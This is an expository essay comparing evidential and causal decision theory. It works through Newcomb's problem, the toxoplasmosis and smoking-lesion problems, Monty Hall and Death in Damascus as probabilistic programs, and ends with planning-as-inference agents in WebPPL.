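# Evidential and causal decision theory as probabilistic programs and sequential environments

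## Two ways to count an action, and the problems that tell them apart

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome (a number for how good it is) by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. The probability of an outcome can depend on the action in two ways. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the action as evidence and uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent takes the action. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of the outcome if the agent brings the action about, and ignores anything the action indicates but does not cause.

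This usually makes no difference. Studying for an exam raises the chance of passing, so learning that a student has studied is good evidence that she will pass. But one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss does not affect the second. EDT and CDT disagree when an action is correlated with some good or bad fact that it does not cause.

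### One action, one hidden state

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put both theories into the same small model. It has three variables. The hidden state s collects the facts that the agent cannot see when it decides, possibly including facts about the agent itself. The action is a. The percept e is what comes back after the action, and it carries the utility u(e). One probability distribution covers all three:

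P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The hidden state comes first and makes some actions more likely than others. The state and action together then produce the percept. The middle factor, P(a | s), is unusual because it is the agent's estimate of its own behaviour, given facts about itself that it has no access to.

For EDT, condition on the action. Summing the model over s and dividing by P(a) gives

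P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a) / P(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) P(e | s, a)

where the last step is Bayes' rule, since P(s) P(a | s) / P(a) is just P(s | a). The evidential value of an action is then Σₑ P(e | a) u(e). The division only makes sense if P(a) is above zero, so the agent cannot be certain in advance that it will not do a.

CDT needs one more tool, the do-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It applies to a distribution that comes with a causal graph, meaning a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and every variable has a factor giving its probability given its direct causes. To compute the effect of do(a), delete the factor for the action and write the chosen value a wherever the action appears in the remaining factors. In the one-step model the factor to delete is P(a | s), which leaves

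P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) P(e | s, a), and so P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) P(e | s, a)

The causal value is Σₑ P(e | do(a)) u(e). *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) does the same thing with equations instead of probabilities. A function computes each variable from its causes and a random error term, and an intervention replaces the action's equation with a constant. In both versions, the action's usual causes no longer affect it, so the action is no longer evidence about them.

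The two formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden states. EDT uses P(s | a), and CDT uses P(s). If the action is equally likely in every hidden state, the weights are the same and the theories must agree, but otherwise they can disagree. Defenders of CDT hold that an action under my control should not change my beliefs about things it cannot affect. Defenders of EDT can reply that an action that is more likely in some states than in others is evidence about the state, whether or not the action causes it.

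### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published this problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box with either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already guessed the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was one-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the guess.

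Everitt and colleagues let the hidden state be the content of the opaque box, full or empty, with probability 0.5 each. The predictor errs with probability ε. Take ε = 0.01. Then P(one-box | full) = 0.99 and P(one-box | empty) = 0.01. (The contents do not reach out and push the agent, of course. The arrow from state to action stands in for whatever facts about the agent the predictor went by.) Bayes' rule gives the probability that the box is full, given one-boxing:

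P(full | one-box) = (0.5 · 0.99) / (0.5 · 0.99 + 0.5 · 0.01) = 0.99

By the same calculation P(full | two-box) = 0.01. With utility equal to dollars, the values are:

| | Conditioning (EDT) | Intervening (CDT) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 · 1,000,000 = **990,000** | 0.5 · 1,000,000 = **500,000** |
| Two boxes | 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = **11,000** | 0.5 · 1,001,000 + 0.5 · 1,000 = **501,000** |

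An evidential agent one-boxes and a causal agent two-boxes. By the causal calculation, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever the prior probability of a full box, because the second box adds $1,000 whether the first is full or empty. Two-boxing is therefore said to "dominate" one-boxing.

The evidential margin does depend on the predictor, but one barely better than chance is enough to favor one-boxing. One-boxing wins when (1 − ε) · 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + ε · 1,000,000, so the error rate ε must be below 0.4995. (The paper's appendix prints this threshold as 49.95, without the percent sign, and the causal value of two-boxing as 500,500.) Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the same threshold as an accuracy above 0.5005, and notes that the accuracy has to exceed 0.55 if the prizes are in the ratio 10 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. Nozick presumed that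 everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks that many people would still take one, and by the calculation above an evidential agent has to.

The definition of "99% accurate" can change EDT's verdict, but not CDT's. Everitt and colleagues fix the probability of each action given the box's contents. The probability of the matching contents given the action is also 0.99 only because they assume the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the prior probability of a full box were instead one in 100,000, with the error rate still 0.01, one-boxing would raise the probability of the million to only about 0.001. One-boxing would then be worth about $989 and two-boxing about $1,000, so the evidential agent would take both boxes, even though the predictor is still right 99 times in 100. Neal avoids this by defining accuracy as the probability that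 the prediction is correct *given the action*, and making it the same for either action.

### Why Savage's formula does not settle it

Most models of rational choice are dualistic, meaning that the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with Alexei, who plays a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, Alexei is not part of it, and choosing well means finding the input with the best output. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means to compare her options. Emmy is an embedded agent (Everitt and colleagues say "physicalistic"). Her surroundings may contain information about her, such as a predictor's notes or a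 parasite in her blood. The factor P(a | s) represents this information.

The classic dualistic theory is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. In the form that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent starts with a probability distribution Pₐ over percepts for each action a, and picks the action with the highest Σₑ Pₐ(e) u(e). For Alexei there is rarely any doubt about what Pₐ should be. For Emmy there are two candidates, P(· | a) and P(· | do(a)), and she has to choose between them before she can use the formula, since both fit it equally well. Savage's agent becomes evidential if Pₐ is the conditional probability and causal if it is the interventional one.

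Savage's original version looks as if it might do better, because it has no Pₐ. It divides the world into states, treats an action as a function f from states to outcomes, and values it at Σₛ P(s) u(f(s)). With "full" and "empty" as the states, this gives the causal figures, 500,000 and 501,000. But one can also divide the world into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", a partition that the *Causal Decision Theory* entry also sets out:

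| | Right (0.99) | Wrong (0.01) | Σₛ P(s) u(f(s)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Two boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |

The same formula, applied to the same problem, now gives the evidential figures. Savage's own conditions don't settle which partition to use, because each partition meets only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes his states as features of the world that the agent does not control, and adds that one of his central axioms is reasonable only if the states are probabilistically independent of the actions. The agent does not control the contents of the box, but they are not independent of its action. Whether the prediction is right is independent of the action (the probability is 0.99 either way), but because the contents are already in place, the agent's choice makes the prediction right or wrong.

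Later theories each give up one of the two. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, which is EDT, drops the independence requirement and makes the probabilities conditional on the action. David Lewis's 1981 version of CDT keeps unconditional probabilities but allows as states only complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. This rules out "right" and "wrong" as states, and it means that a modeller has to know the causal structure before writing down the table.

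### The toxoplasmosis problem

Newcomb's problem tends to win sympathy for EDT, because agents who follow it get the million. A second problem, which Everitt and colleagues take from a 2013 report by Alex Altair, counts against EDT. In an imagined world, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant, and infected people are more likely to do it, but petting doesn't affect whether the agent is infected or ill. The older form is the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Everitt and colleagues find that version confusing because smoking is known to cause lung cancer. Sjölander points out that a statistician would recognise both problems as confounding, in which a common cause produces a correlation between two things that need not affect each other.

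The hidden state is infected or healthy, each with probability 0.5. An infected agent pets with probability 0.8, and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to the utility and infection subtracts 10, so the utilities are −9 (infected, petting), −10 (infected, not petting), 1 (healthy, petting) and 0 (healthy, not petting). Bayes' rule gives P(infected | pet) = 0.8 and P(infected | not pet) = 0.2.

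| | Conditioning (EDT) | Intervening (CDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 0.8 · (−9) + 0.2 · 1 = **−7** | 0.5 · (−9) + 0.5 · 1 = **−4** |
| Do not pet | 0.2 · (−10) + 0.8 · 0 = **−2** | 0.5 · (−10) + 0.5 · 0 = **−5** |

The causal agent pets the kitten because it counts only the gain of 1 from petting, which is the same in every state. The evidential agent leaves the kitten alone because it also counts petting as evidence of infection. That evidence raises the probability of infection from 0.2 to 0.8, and infection means a loss of 10, so petting has an added expected loss of 0.6 · 10 = 6 and a net loss of 5. Newcomb's problem has the same structure with the signs reversed. One-boxing loses $1,000 for certain, but as evidence that the $1,000,000 is there it adds 0.98 · $1,000,000 in expectation, for a net gain of $979,000.

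Everitt and colleagues judge both problems by whether the agent "wins", meaning gets the most utility. They count one-boxing and petting as the winning moves, so each theory loses once, and they conclude that neither can be the final answer. Many causal theorists reject that standard. They accept that one-boxers end up richer but reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. (Of 931 respondents to a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% one.) Sjölander complains, with some justice, that both camps declare winners without saying what they are measuring. He measures the average utility of a population if someone could set the decision theory that everyone in it follows. If the agents have correct beliefs and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, the result depends on how much a switch from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that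 the predictor expects two-boxing. The causal population does better if the rise is less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001, and the evidential population does better if it is more. Neither of the tables above contains the size of that rise, since they evaluate single actions by agents whose theory is already fixed.

The evidential verdict on the kitten can also change if the agent can feel its own urges. Suppose that the parasite influences petting only by producing an urge to pet, and that the agent can feel this urge. An agent that feels it should already put its chance of infection at, say, 0.8. Its choice then provides no further evidence, so the probability is 0.8 for both actions. The expected utility of petting is now 0.8 · (−9) + 0.2 · 1 = −7 and that of abstaining is 0.8 · (−10) = −8, so the evidential agent pets the kitten. Philosophers call this the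 tickle defence of EDT, and Ellery Eells argued on similar lines that EDT, properly applied, takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Critics, including Lewis, replied that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires well enough for the defence to work, and that a theory of choice should cover those agents too.

Neal finds the same weakness in a quiz-show version of Newcomb's problem that Viger, Hefer and Viger published in 2019. The predictor asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, so even EDT recommends taking the $1,000. For a problem to separate the two theories, the action and the hidden state must still be correlated given everything the agent knows when it decides. Neal makes this an explicit condition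 on any genuine Newcomb problem. In the one-step model the condition is implicit in the decision to put certain facts into s and leave them there.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw random values. Over many runs it returns different results with different frequencies, so its text defines a probability distribution. *Conditioning*, a chapter of an online tutorial in the probabilistic language Church, starts from a program that draws three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and adds them up. To find the probability that the first digit is 1 given that the sum is at least 2, we can run the program many times, discard every run in which the sum is below 2, and count how often the first digit is 1 in the rest. This method is called rejection sampling. Of the eight equally likely outcomes, four have a sum of at least 2,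 and the first digit is 1 in three of those, so the answer is 0.75. This agrees with the textbook definition of conditional probability, which is the probability that both things happen divided by the probability of the condition.

Here is Newcomb's problem in the same style:

```
box <- "full" with probability 0.5, otherwise "empty"

if box = "full":
    action <- "one" with probability 0.99, otherwise "two"
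if box = "empty":
    action <- "one" with probability 0.01, otherwise "two"

payoff <- 0
if box = "full":    add 1,000,000 to payoff
if action = "two":  add 1,000 to payoff

keep this run only if action = "one"
return payoff
```

The first line samples the hidden state from P(s). The next block samples the action from P(a | s), and the payoff lines compute the percept, which in this problem involves no further chance. The "keep" line does the conditioning, and the last line returns the value of interest. With two random draws there are only four possible runs, so there is no need to sample. One can list them all, multiply the probabilities along each, and rescale the survivors so that they sum to one:

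| Box | Action | Probability of run | Payoff | Rescaled, keeping "one" | Rescaled, keeping "two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | one | 0.5 · 0.99 = 0.495 | 1,000,000 | 0.99 | – |
| full | two | 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.005 | 1,001,000 | – | 0.01 |
| empty | one | 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 | – |
| empty | two | 0.5 · 0.99 = 0.495 | 1,000 | – | 0.99 |

Keeping "one" leaves two runs with a total probability of 0.5. Dividing their probabilities, 0.495 and 0.005, by 0.5 gives 0.99 and 0.01, so the average payoff is 990,000. Keeping "two" instead gives an average payoff of 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = 11,000. These are the evidential values, computed without writing out Bayes' rule. Only the numbers change for the kitten problem, which uses 0.8 and 0.2 in the action block and the four utilities in place of the payoffs.

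The causal values come from removing the "keep" line and setting the action by hand instead of drawing it. The box is then full in half of the runs whichever action is set, so the averages are 500,000 for "one" and 501,000 for "two". Unlike conditioning, this method depends on the order of the lines. Suppose the program instead draws the action first, at fifty-fifty, and then fills the box with probability 0.99 after "one" and 0.01 after "two". The four runs have the same probabilities as before, so conditioning still gives 990,000 and 11,000. But setting the action by hand now gives the same values, because in this program the action affects whether the box is filled.

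## Evidential choice as conditioning in a sample-and-observe language

The "keep" line alone implemented evidential choice in the last program. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, built a small language around lines of this kind. They argue that puzzles such as Newcomb's problem stay controversial partly because people state them in ordinary language, which leaves some assumptions unstated. A formal language requires people to state those assumptions.

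The language has three main kinds of statement. An arrow draws a value and names it, so `car ← UNIFORM{L, M, R}` puts a car behind the left, middle or right door with equal probability. OBSERVE removes every run that violates a given condition. RETURN names the variables whose distribution we want.

OBSERVE can appear anywhere in a program, so some runs may drop out before others have finished. Di Lavore and colleagues track this with subdistributions. A subdistribution on a set X is a function σ from X to the numbers between 0 and 1 that is above zero for only finitely many elements and satisfies Σₓ σ(x) ≤ 1. The missing mass is the probability that a run has failed an observation. Dividing by the total remaining mass (the "validity") at the end gives an ordinary distribution, whose probabilities sum to one.

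### Monty Hall and Monty Fall

In the Monty Hall problem, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The player picks the middle door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to show a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. In this case he opens the left door. Should the player switch to the right door?

```
1  car  ← UNIFORM{L, M, R}
2  host ← CASE car OF
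            L: R
            M: L or R, with probability 1/2 each
            R: L
3  OBSERVE(host = L)
4  RETURN(car)
```

| After line | Subdistribution (car, then host) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 L, 1/3 M, 1/3 R | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 (L, R), 1/6 (M, L), 1/6 (M, R), 1/3 (R, L) | 1 |
| 3 | 1/6 (M, L), 1/3 (R, L) | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/6 M, 1/3 R | 1/2 |

Dividing by 1/2 gives a probability of 1/3 for the middle door and 2/3 for the right one, so the player should switch.

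In Jeffrey Rosenthal's variant, Monty Fall, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally knocks open the left door, revealing a goat. Di Lavore and colleagues leave the host out of this program and observe only that the car is not on the left. The middle and right doors keep 1/3 each, and dividing by their total of 2/3 gives each a probability of 1/2, so switching no longer helps.

We can also write the two games so that they differ in a single line. For Monty Fall, we keep the host in the program but have him fall against the left or right door with equal probability, wherever the car is. In both games, we observe that he opened the left door and that the car is not there. The second observation removes nothing in Monty Hall, since the host never reveals the car. In Monty Fall, the two remaining cases, car in the middle and car on the right, have mass 1/6 each. In Monty Hall, they have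 mass 1/6 and 1/3, because the host always opens the left door when the car is on the right, but only half the time when it is in the middle.

### Newcomb's problem with small stakes

Di Lavore and colleagues put $1 in the visible box and either $10 or nothing in the other. Here is their program, with the labels changed to match the earlier one:

```
1  prediction ← UNIFORM{one, two}
2  choice     ← UNIFORM{one, two}
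3  OBSERVE(prediction = choice)
4  outcome    ← payoff for (prediction, choice)
5  OBSERVE(choice = one)        [second version: choice = two]
6  RETURN(outcome)
```

The first two lines give four pairs of prediction and choice, with mass 1/4 each. Line 3 removes the two in which prediction and choice differ, and line 5 leaves one. One-boxing therefore returns $10 and two-boxing returns $1.

For a predictor that is right 80% of the time, they replace line 3 with two lines. The first draws a variable called "correctness", which is true with probability 4/5 if prediction and choice match and 1/5 if they don't. The second observes that it is true. All four pairs now survive:

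| Prediction | Choice | Mass, perfect predictor | Mass, 80% predictor | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | 1/4 | 1/5 | $10 |
| one | two | 0 | 1/20 | $11 |
| two | one | 0 | 1/20 | $0 |
| two | two | 1/4 | 1/5 | $1 |

For each choice, the probability mass left after conditioning is 1/4. One-boxing pays an average of 4/5 · 10 + 1/5 · 0 = $8, and two-boxing pays an average of 4/5 · 1 + 1/5 · 11 = $3. The authors comment that one-boxing makes less sense when the predictor is imperfect, but it still averages $5 more here. If the predictor's accuracy is q, the averages are 10q and 11 − 10q, so the recommendation changes only at q = 0.55, which matches Neal's threshold.

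The paper's broader message is that proper formalisation dispels confusion. I think this is right about Monty Hall, where, as Rosenthal suggested, people who reject the answer of 2/3 may be picturing a different host. But two people can agree on every fact in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about line 5. A causal theorist would object that OBSERVE lets the choice count as evidence about the prediction, an assumption the program makes visible but does not justify.

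### Processes that can fail

Two of the three authors, Di Lavore and Román, had already worked out the theory behind the language in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023). They wanted a minimal mathematical framework for stating decision problems and solving them by EDT.

They start from category theory. A category here is a collection of processes with specified input and output types. In these categories we can run processes one after another or side by side, and we can copy or discard any value that passes between them. Copying a value differs from running the process again. If I toss a coin once and copy the result, the two copies always agree, but two separate tosses often don't.

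A Markov category, in their usage, has two further properties. Every process is total, meaning that it always delivers an output, so running it and throwing the output away is the same as not running it. And every process f with two outputs splits into a step m that produces the first output and a step c that produces the second given the first:

f(y, z | x) = m(y | x) · c(z | x, y)

The step c is a "conditional", the general form of a conditional probability. OBSERVE violates the first property, totality, because it can fail, and discarding its output does not undo the failure. Di Lavore and Román therefore drop this requirement but keep conditionals, which gives a *partial* Markov category. Their main example is the category of processes that output subdistributions.

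To express observations they add a comparator, which takes two values, passes on their common value if they are equal, and fails otherwise. For subdistributions it is

μ(x | x₁, x₂) = 1 if x = x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise.

The comparator obeys a few algebraic rules. For example, copying a value and then comparing the two copies gives back the original value. `OBSERVE(prediction = choice)` applies the comparator to two random values, and `OBSERVE(choice = one)` applies it to a random value and a constant.

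The third ingredient is normalisation, which rescales what survives. If ⊥ stands for failure, the normalised version of f is

n(f)(y | x) = f(y | x) / (1 − f(⊥ | x))

This is undefined when f is certain to fail. In *Partial Markov Categories*, an extended version of the 2023 paper, Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025) describe normalisation as a way of splitting a process in two. The first part decides whether the process fails, and the second produces the normalised output if it doesn't. They prove that n(f ; g) = n(n(f) ; g), where f ; g means f followed by g, so we can rescale the results so far at any point without changing the final answer.

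Rescaling the *rest* of the computation separately for each input, however, can change the answer, as the Monty Hall problem shows. Let f place the car, and let g be the host's move together with the observation that he opened the left door. If the car is on the right, g always succeeds, and if it is in the middle, g succeeds half the time. Normalising g by itself turns both success rates into 1, which discards the evidence they provide about where the car is and gives the familiar wrong answer of 1/2 for each of the two doors.

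Bayes' theorem also has a version in this framework. Suppose that we have a prior σ over some hidden quantity x, and that a process c turns x into something visible, y. The Bayesian inversion of c runs the other way, from y back to x:

c†(x | y) = c(y | x) σ(x) / Σₓ′ c(y | x′) σ(x′)

Di Lavore and Román prove that drawing x, running c and observing a definite y gives the same result as feeding y into this inversion, up to a constant factor. In Monty Hall, σ is uniform over the doors, c is the host's rule, y is the left door, and the constant is the validity, 1/2. They call the theorem "synthetic" because they derive it from the rules for copying, comparing and splitting, without assuming that the processes are tables of probabilities, so it holds in any category that satisfies those rules.

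Continuous quantities need more care, since any exact value typically has probability zero and a simple comparator would always fail. EDT only ever observes that the agent took one particular action, so Di Lavore and Román show how to add only observations of definite values to any Markov category, and how to compute the results from its existing conditionals. Judea Pearl and Richard Jeffrey proposed rules for updating on uncertain evidence that can give different answers, but the paper proves that they agree when the evidence is a single definite value.

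### EDT as an observation of one's own action

A decision problem, for Di Lavore and Román, consists of an environment, an agent and a process that returns the utility. The environment w produces two values, c and o, and the agent sees only o. The agent a takes o and produces an action. The last process, f, takes c and the action, fails if they violate the description of the problem, and otherwise returns the utility u. EDT compares the agent's action with a fixed action x, normalises the result and computes the average utility. It recommends the x with the highest average. For finite problems, this means maximising

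V(x) = Σᵤ u · W(u, x) / Σᵤ W(u, x), where W(u, x) = Σ w(c, o) · a(x | o) · f(u | c, x)

and the sum in W runs over all pairs c and o. W(u, x) is the total mass of the runs in which the agent does x and gets u, so V(x) is the expected utility conditional on x. The agent inside the model does not deliberate at all. In the paper's code for Newcomb's problem its action is a fair coin toss, and a separate function runs the program once for each action and picks the better one.

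If the predictor is perfect and the utilities are 1,000 for the opaque box and 1 for the visible one, then V(one) = 1,000 and V(two) = 1, so EDT takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking adds 1 to utility and cancer subtracts 1,000. EDT abstains if conditioning on smoking raises the probability of cancer by more than 0.001. Di Lavore and Román report that EDT abstains and CDT smokes.

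### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the big prize (here 1,000 instead of the usual million) is there before choosing. Di Lavore and Román write that, "perhaps surprisingly", EDT still takes one box, by the same reasoning as before. This surprised me too, because an agent looking at a full box already knows the prize is there, so one-boxing can't be further evidence for it.

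This happens because V(x) conditions on the action x but sums over the agent's observation o instead of conditioning on it. It therefore gives the value of one-boxing as judged by someone who has not yet seen o.

To judge it from in front of a full box, add the line `OBSERVE(prediction = one)` to the small-stakes program. The table of runs above then gives the values:

| | Not conditioning on what the agent sees | Conditioning on a full box |
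|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, one box | $10 | $10 |
| Perfect predictor, two boxes | $1 | undefined |
| 80% predictor, one box | $8 | $10 |
| 80% predictor, two boxes | $3 | $11 |

With a perfect predictor, no run combines a full box with two-boxing. The remaining mass is zero and can't be normalised, so EDT can't compare the two actions. The first section excluded this case by requiring every action to have positive probability.

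With a fallible predictor, an agent that sees a full box gets $1 more by two-boxing. The run with a full box and two-boxing has a mass of only 1/20, but it is the only run left after both observations, so rescaling raises its mass to 1 and the payoff is certainly $11. The predictor's accuracy cancels out, so two-boxing would still win at 99.9999% or any higher accuracy short of 100%. If the agent sees an empty box, two-boxing yields $1 and one-boxing yields nothing.

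I'd say that EDT's value for one-boxing is right for a plan to take one box whatever turns up, but not for the decision of someone who is already looking at the money. EDT normally conditions on everything the agent knows, and Di Lavore and colleagues insist on this themselves in the sailor's child problem. A sailor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he has one child, in a port chosen at random from two, and if it lands tails, he has one child in each port. You are his child in port A. Conditioning on his having a child there gives a probability of 1/3 that you are his only child, while leaving out that observation gives 1/2. Di Lavore and colleagues include the observation and treat it like any other evidence. If the program should include the fact that you exist, it should also include what you see in the box.

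The same choice about o matters in the smoking lesion problem. The paper's environment produces a pair, the gene and the desire to smoke, and the desire is naturally read as the o on which the agent acts. If we also condition on the desire, EDT smokes, as in the tickle defence.

### A constraint in place of a mechanism

In the Newcomb program, the prediction and the choice are independent coin tosses, and the predictor looks accurate only because line 3 discards the half of the runs in which they disagree. The discarded runs don't correspond to anything in the story, but this doesn't matter for EDT, because its answer depends only on the proportions among the remaining runs.

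For CDT it does matter. If we replace line 2 with `choice ← two` and leave line 3 in place, the surviving prediction is "two" and the payoff is $1, while setting the choice to "one" gives $10. These are the evidential values, because the constraint forces the prediction to match whatever action we set. If we delete line 3 instead, the prediction is "one" half the time whatever we choose, so one-boxing averages $5 and two-boxing $6, which gives CDT's usual verdict. We can't tell from the program which intervention is correct, because that depends on whether line 3 describes a law that would still hold if someone changed the action from outside, or just a correlation that has held so far.

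The rules of the language make this ambiguity hard to avoid. `OBSERVE(x = y)` means the same as `OBSERVE(y = x)`, and after it either variable can replace the other. Two neighbouring lines can also be swapped if neither uses the other's result, so the program is the same whether the prediction comes before or after the choice, and would also be the same if the agent were guessing what the predictor had done.

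Di Lavore and Román's program for Death in Damascus links choice and prediction through a common cause instead of a constraint. In the story, Death has promised to come for a merchant the next day. The merchant can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts perfectly, will be waiting in whichever city he picks. Surviving adds 1,000 to the merchant's utility and the journey subtracts 1. The program draws a merchant who is a fleer, a stayer or a coin-tosser, with probability 1/3 each, and Death picks a city after seeing which type he is. If the merchant is a coin-tosser, Death tosses a separate coin. The merchant's type therefore affects both where he goes and where Death goes.

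This means that we can compute both kinds of value. For the evidential ones, observe the merchant's strategy. For the causal ones, set the strategy by hand but let Death respond to the type that the program drew:

| | Observing the strategy | Setting the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 500 |
| Flee to Aleppo | −1 | 499 |
| Toss a coin | 499.5 | 499.5 |

Without the coin, EDT stays, since the merchant will die either way and might as well save himself the trip. With the coin, EDT tosses it, because Death can't predict the result and each toss gives an even chance of survival. These are also the paper's verdicts. (It prints 445.5 as the value of the coin, but its own payoffs give 499.5. Its payoff table also seems to swap the two outcomes in which Death finds the merchant.)

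With these numbers, CDT favours staying in Damascus even when the coin is available, because Death is equally likely to be in either city and staying saves the cost of the trip. This recommendation depends on the mix of merchants. If most were stayers, Death would probably be in Damascus, and CDT would favour fleeing. The evidential values don't depend on the mix, as long as every type has nonzero probability.

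Di Lavore and Román leave a comprehensive comparison of EDT with other decision theories for future work. They suggest that interventions could be analysed in "freely generated" categories, which, roughly, keep the diagram of a process as well as the probabilities it produces. The 2024 paper shows why OBSERVE makes this difficult. Programs without OBSERVE correspond one to one with networks of processes joined by directed wires, so we can intervene on an action by cutting the wires that lead into it. An OBSERVE that equates two variables joins them without a direction, so there is no incoming wire to cut.

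## Agents written as inference inside inference

In Di Lavore and Román's code for Newcomb's problem, the agent's action is a coin toss, and a separate function outside the model compares the results. Some probabilistic languages can put the comparison inside the model. Church, which is based on Lisp, and WebPPL, which is based on JavaScript, treat inference as an ordinary function that any program can call. A program can therefore contain an agent that runs an inference to decide what to do, and that inference can contain another agent that does the same. Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014), in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, used this to model people who think about each other's thinking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, built an interactive textbook on it. (WebPPL no longer has active maintainers, so the book runs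 on a frozen build from 2019.)

### Acting by assuming success

In *Inference about inference*, another chapter of the Church tutorial, Sally stands at a vending machine and wants a cookie. This code follows the WebPPL version in *Social cognition*, slightly simplified:

```
var chooseAction = function(goal, transition) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(['a', 'b'])
    condition(transition(action) === goal)
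    return action
  })
}
```

`uniformDraw` picks a button at random, and `transition` gives the food that comes out. `condition` works like OBSERVE and keeps only the runs in which that food is the goal, and `Infer` returns the resulting distribution of buttons. If button a gives a bagel and button b a cookie, Sally always presses b. The inference starts from the assumption that she got her cookie and works back to the button she must have pressed. This is usually called planning as inference.

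Suppose each button gives the right food only nine times in ten. Sally now presses b 90% of the time and a 10% of the time, although pressing b every time would get her more cookies. She does this because the function weights each button by its prior probability times its chance of success, instead of maximizing the chance of success.

A goal that Sally either reaches or misses also leaves no room for degrees of success. For graded utilities, Evans and colleagues replace `condition` with `factor(x)`, which keeps every run but multiplies its weight by eˣ. Their "softmax" agent looks like this:

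```
var softMaxAgent = function(alpha) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions)
    var expectedUtility = expectation(Infer(function() {
      return utility(transition(action))
    }))
    factor(alpha * expectedUtility)
    return action
  })
}
```

The inner `Infer` works out what could happen after the action, and `expectation` averages the utilities. The outer one then chooses each action with probability

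C(a) ∝ exp(α · E[U | a])

where E[U | a] is the inner average. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches an agent that always maximises expected utility. Evans and colleagues want some randomness because one of their aims is to infer people's preferences from their choices, and people don't always choose what is best for them.

In their example, Tom is deciding where to eat. A meal can be bad, good or spectacular, with utilities −10, 6 and 8. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at the Italian restaurant and 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 at the French one. The expected utility is 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one, so at α = 1 Tom chooses the French restaurant about 89% of the time.

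### Why the inner inference matters

It is tempting to simplify the softmax agent by deleting the inner inference and weighting each run by the utility it happens to produce:

```
var jointAgent = function(alpha) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actions)
    factor(alpha * utility(transition(action)))
    return action
  })
}
```

A single joint inference now covers both the action and its outcome. But an action's total weight is the average of exp(utility), where the nested agent used exp(average utility). Consider a choice between a sure 6 and an even chance of 10 or 0. At α = 1, the weights for this choice and for Tom's are:

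| | Expected utility | Nested weight | Joint weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 6 | 6 | 403 | 403 |
| Even chance of 10 or 0 | 5 | 148 | 11,014 |
| French restaurant | 5.3 | 200 | 512 |
| Italian restaurant | 3.2 | 25 | 838 |

The nested agent takes the sure 6 about 73% of the time, while the joint agent takes the gamble about 96% of the time. The joint agent gives so much weight to the best outcomes that it treats the gamble as worth a sure 9.3. Tom also changes restaurants, choosing the Italian one in 62% of runs.

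Raising α makes the nested agent more rational, but it makes this problem worse. With a high α, the joint agent picks whichever action has the best possible outcome, almost regardless of how likely that outcome is. It prefers the sure 6 only when α is below about 0.08, where its choices are close to random.

We could also fix this without nesting, by rescaling utility to lie between 0 and 1 and treating it as a probability of success. It is as if Sally got her cookie with probability 0.6 from the sure 6 and 0.5 on average from the gamble. Conditioning on success then favours the right action, but only by 55% to 45%.

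Control as inference, which uses probabilistic inference to plan over many steps, often infers actions and outcomes jointly. It adds "optimality variables" to the model, which are made-up observations, one per step, each true with probability proportional to exp(reward). Conditioning on all of them being true has the same effect as putting `factor(reward)` at each step, so it favours lucky runs as well as good actions.

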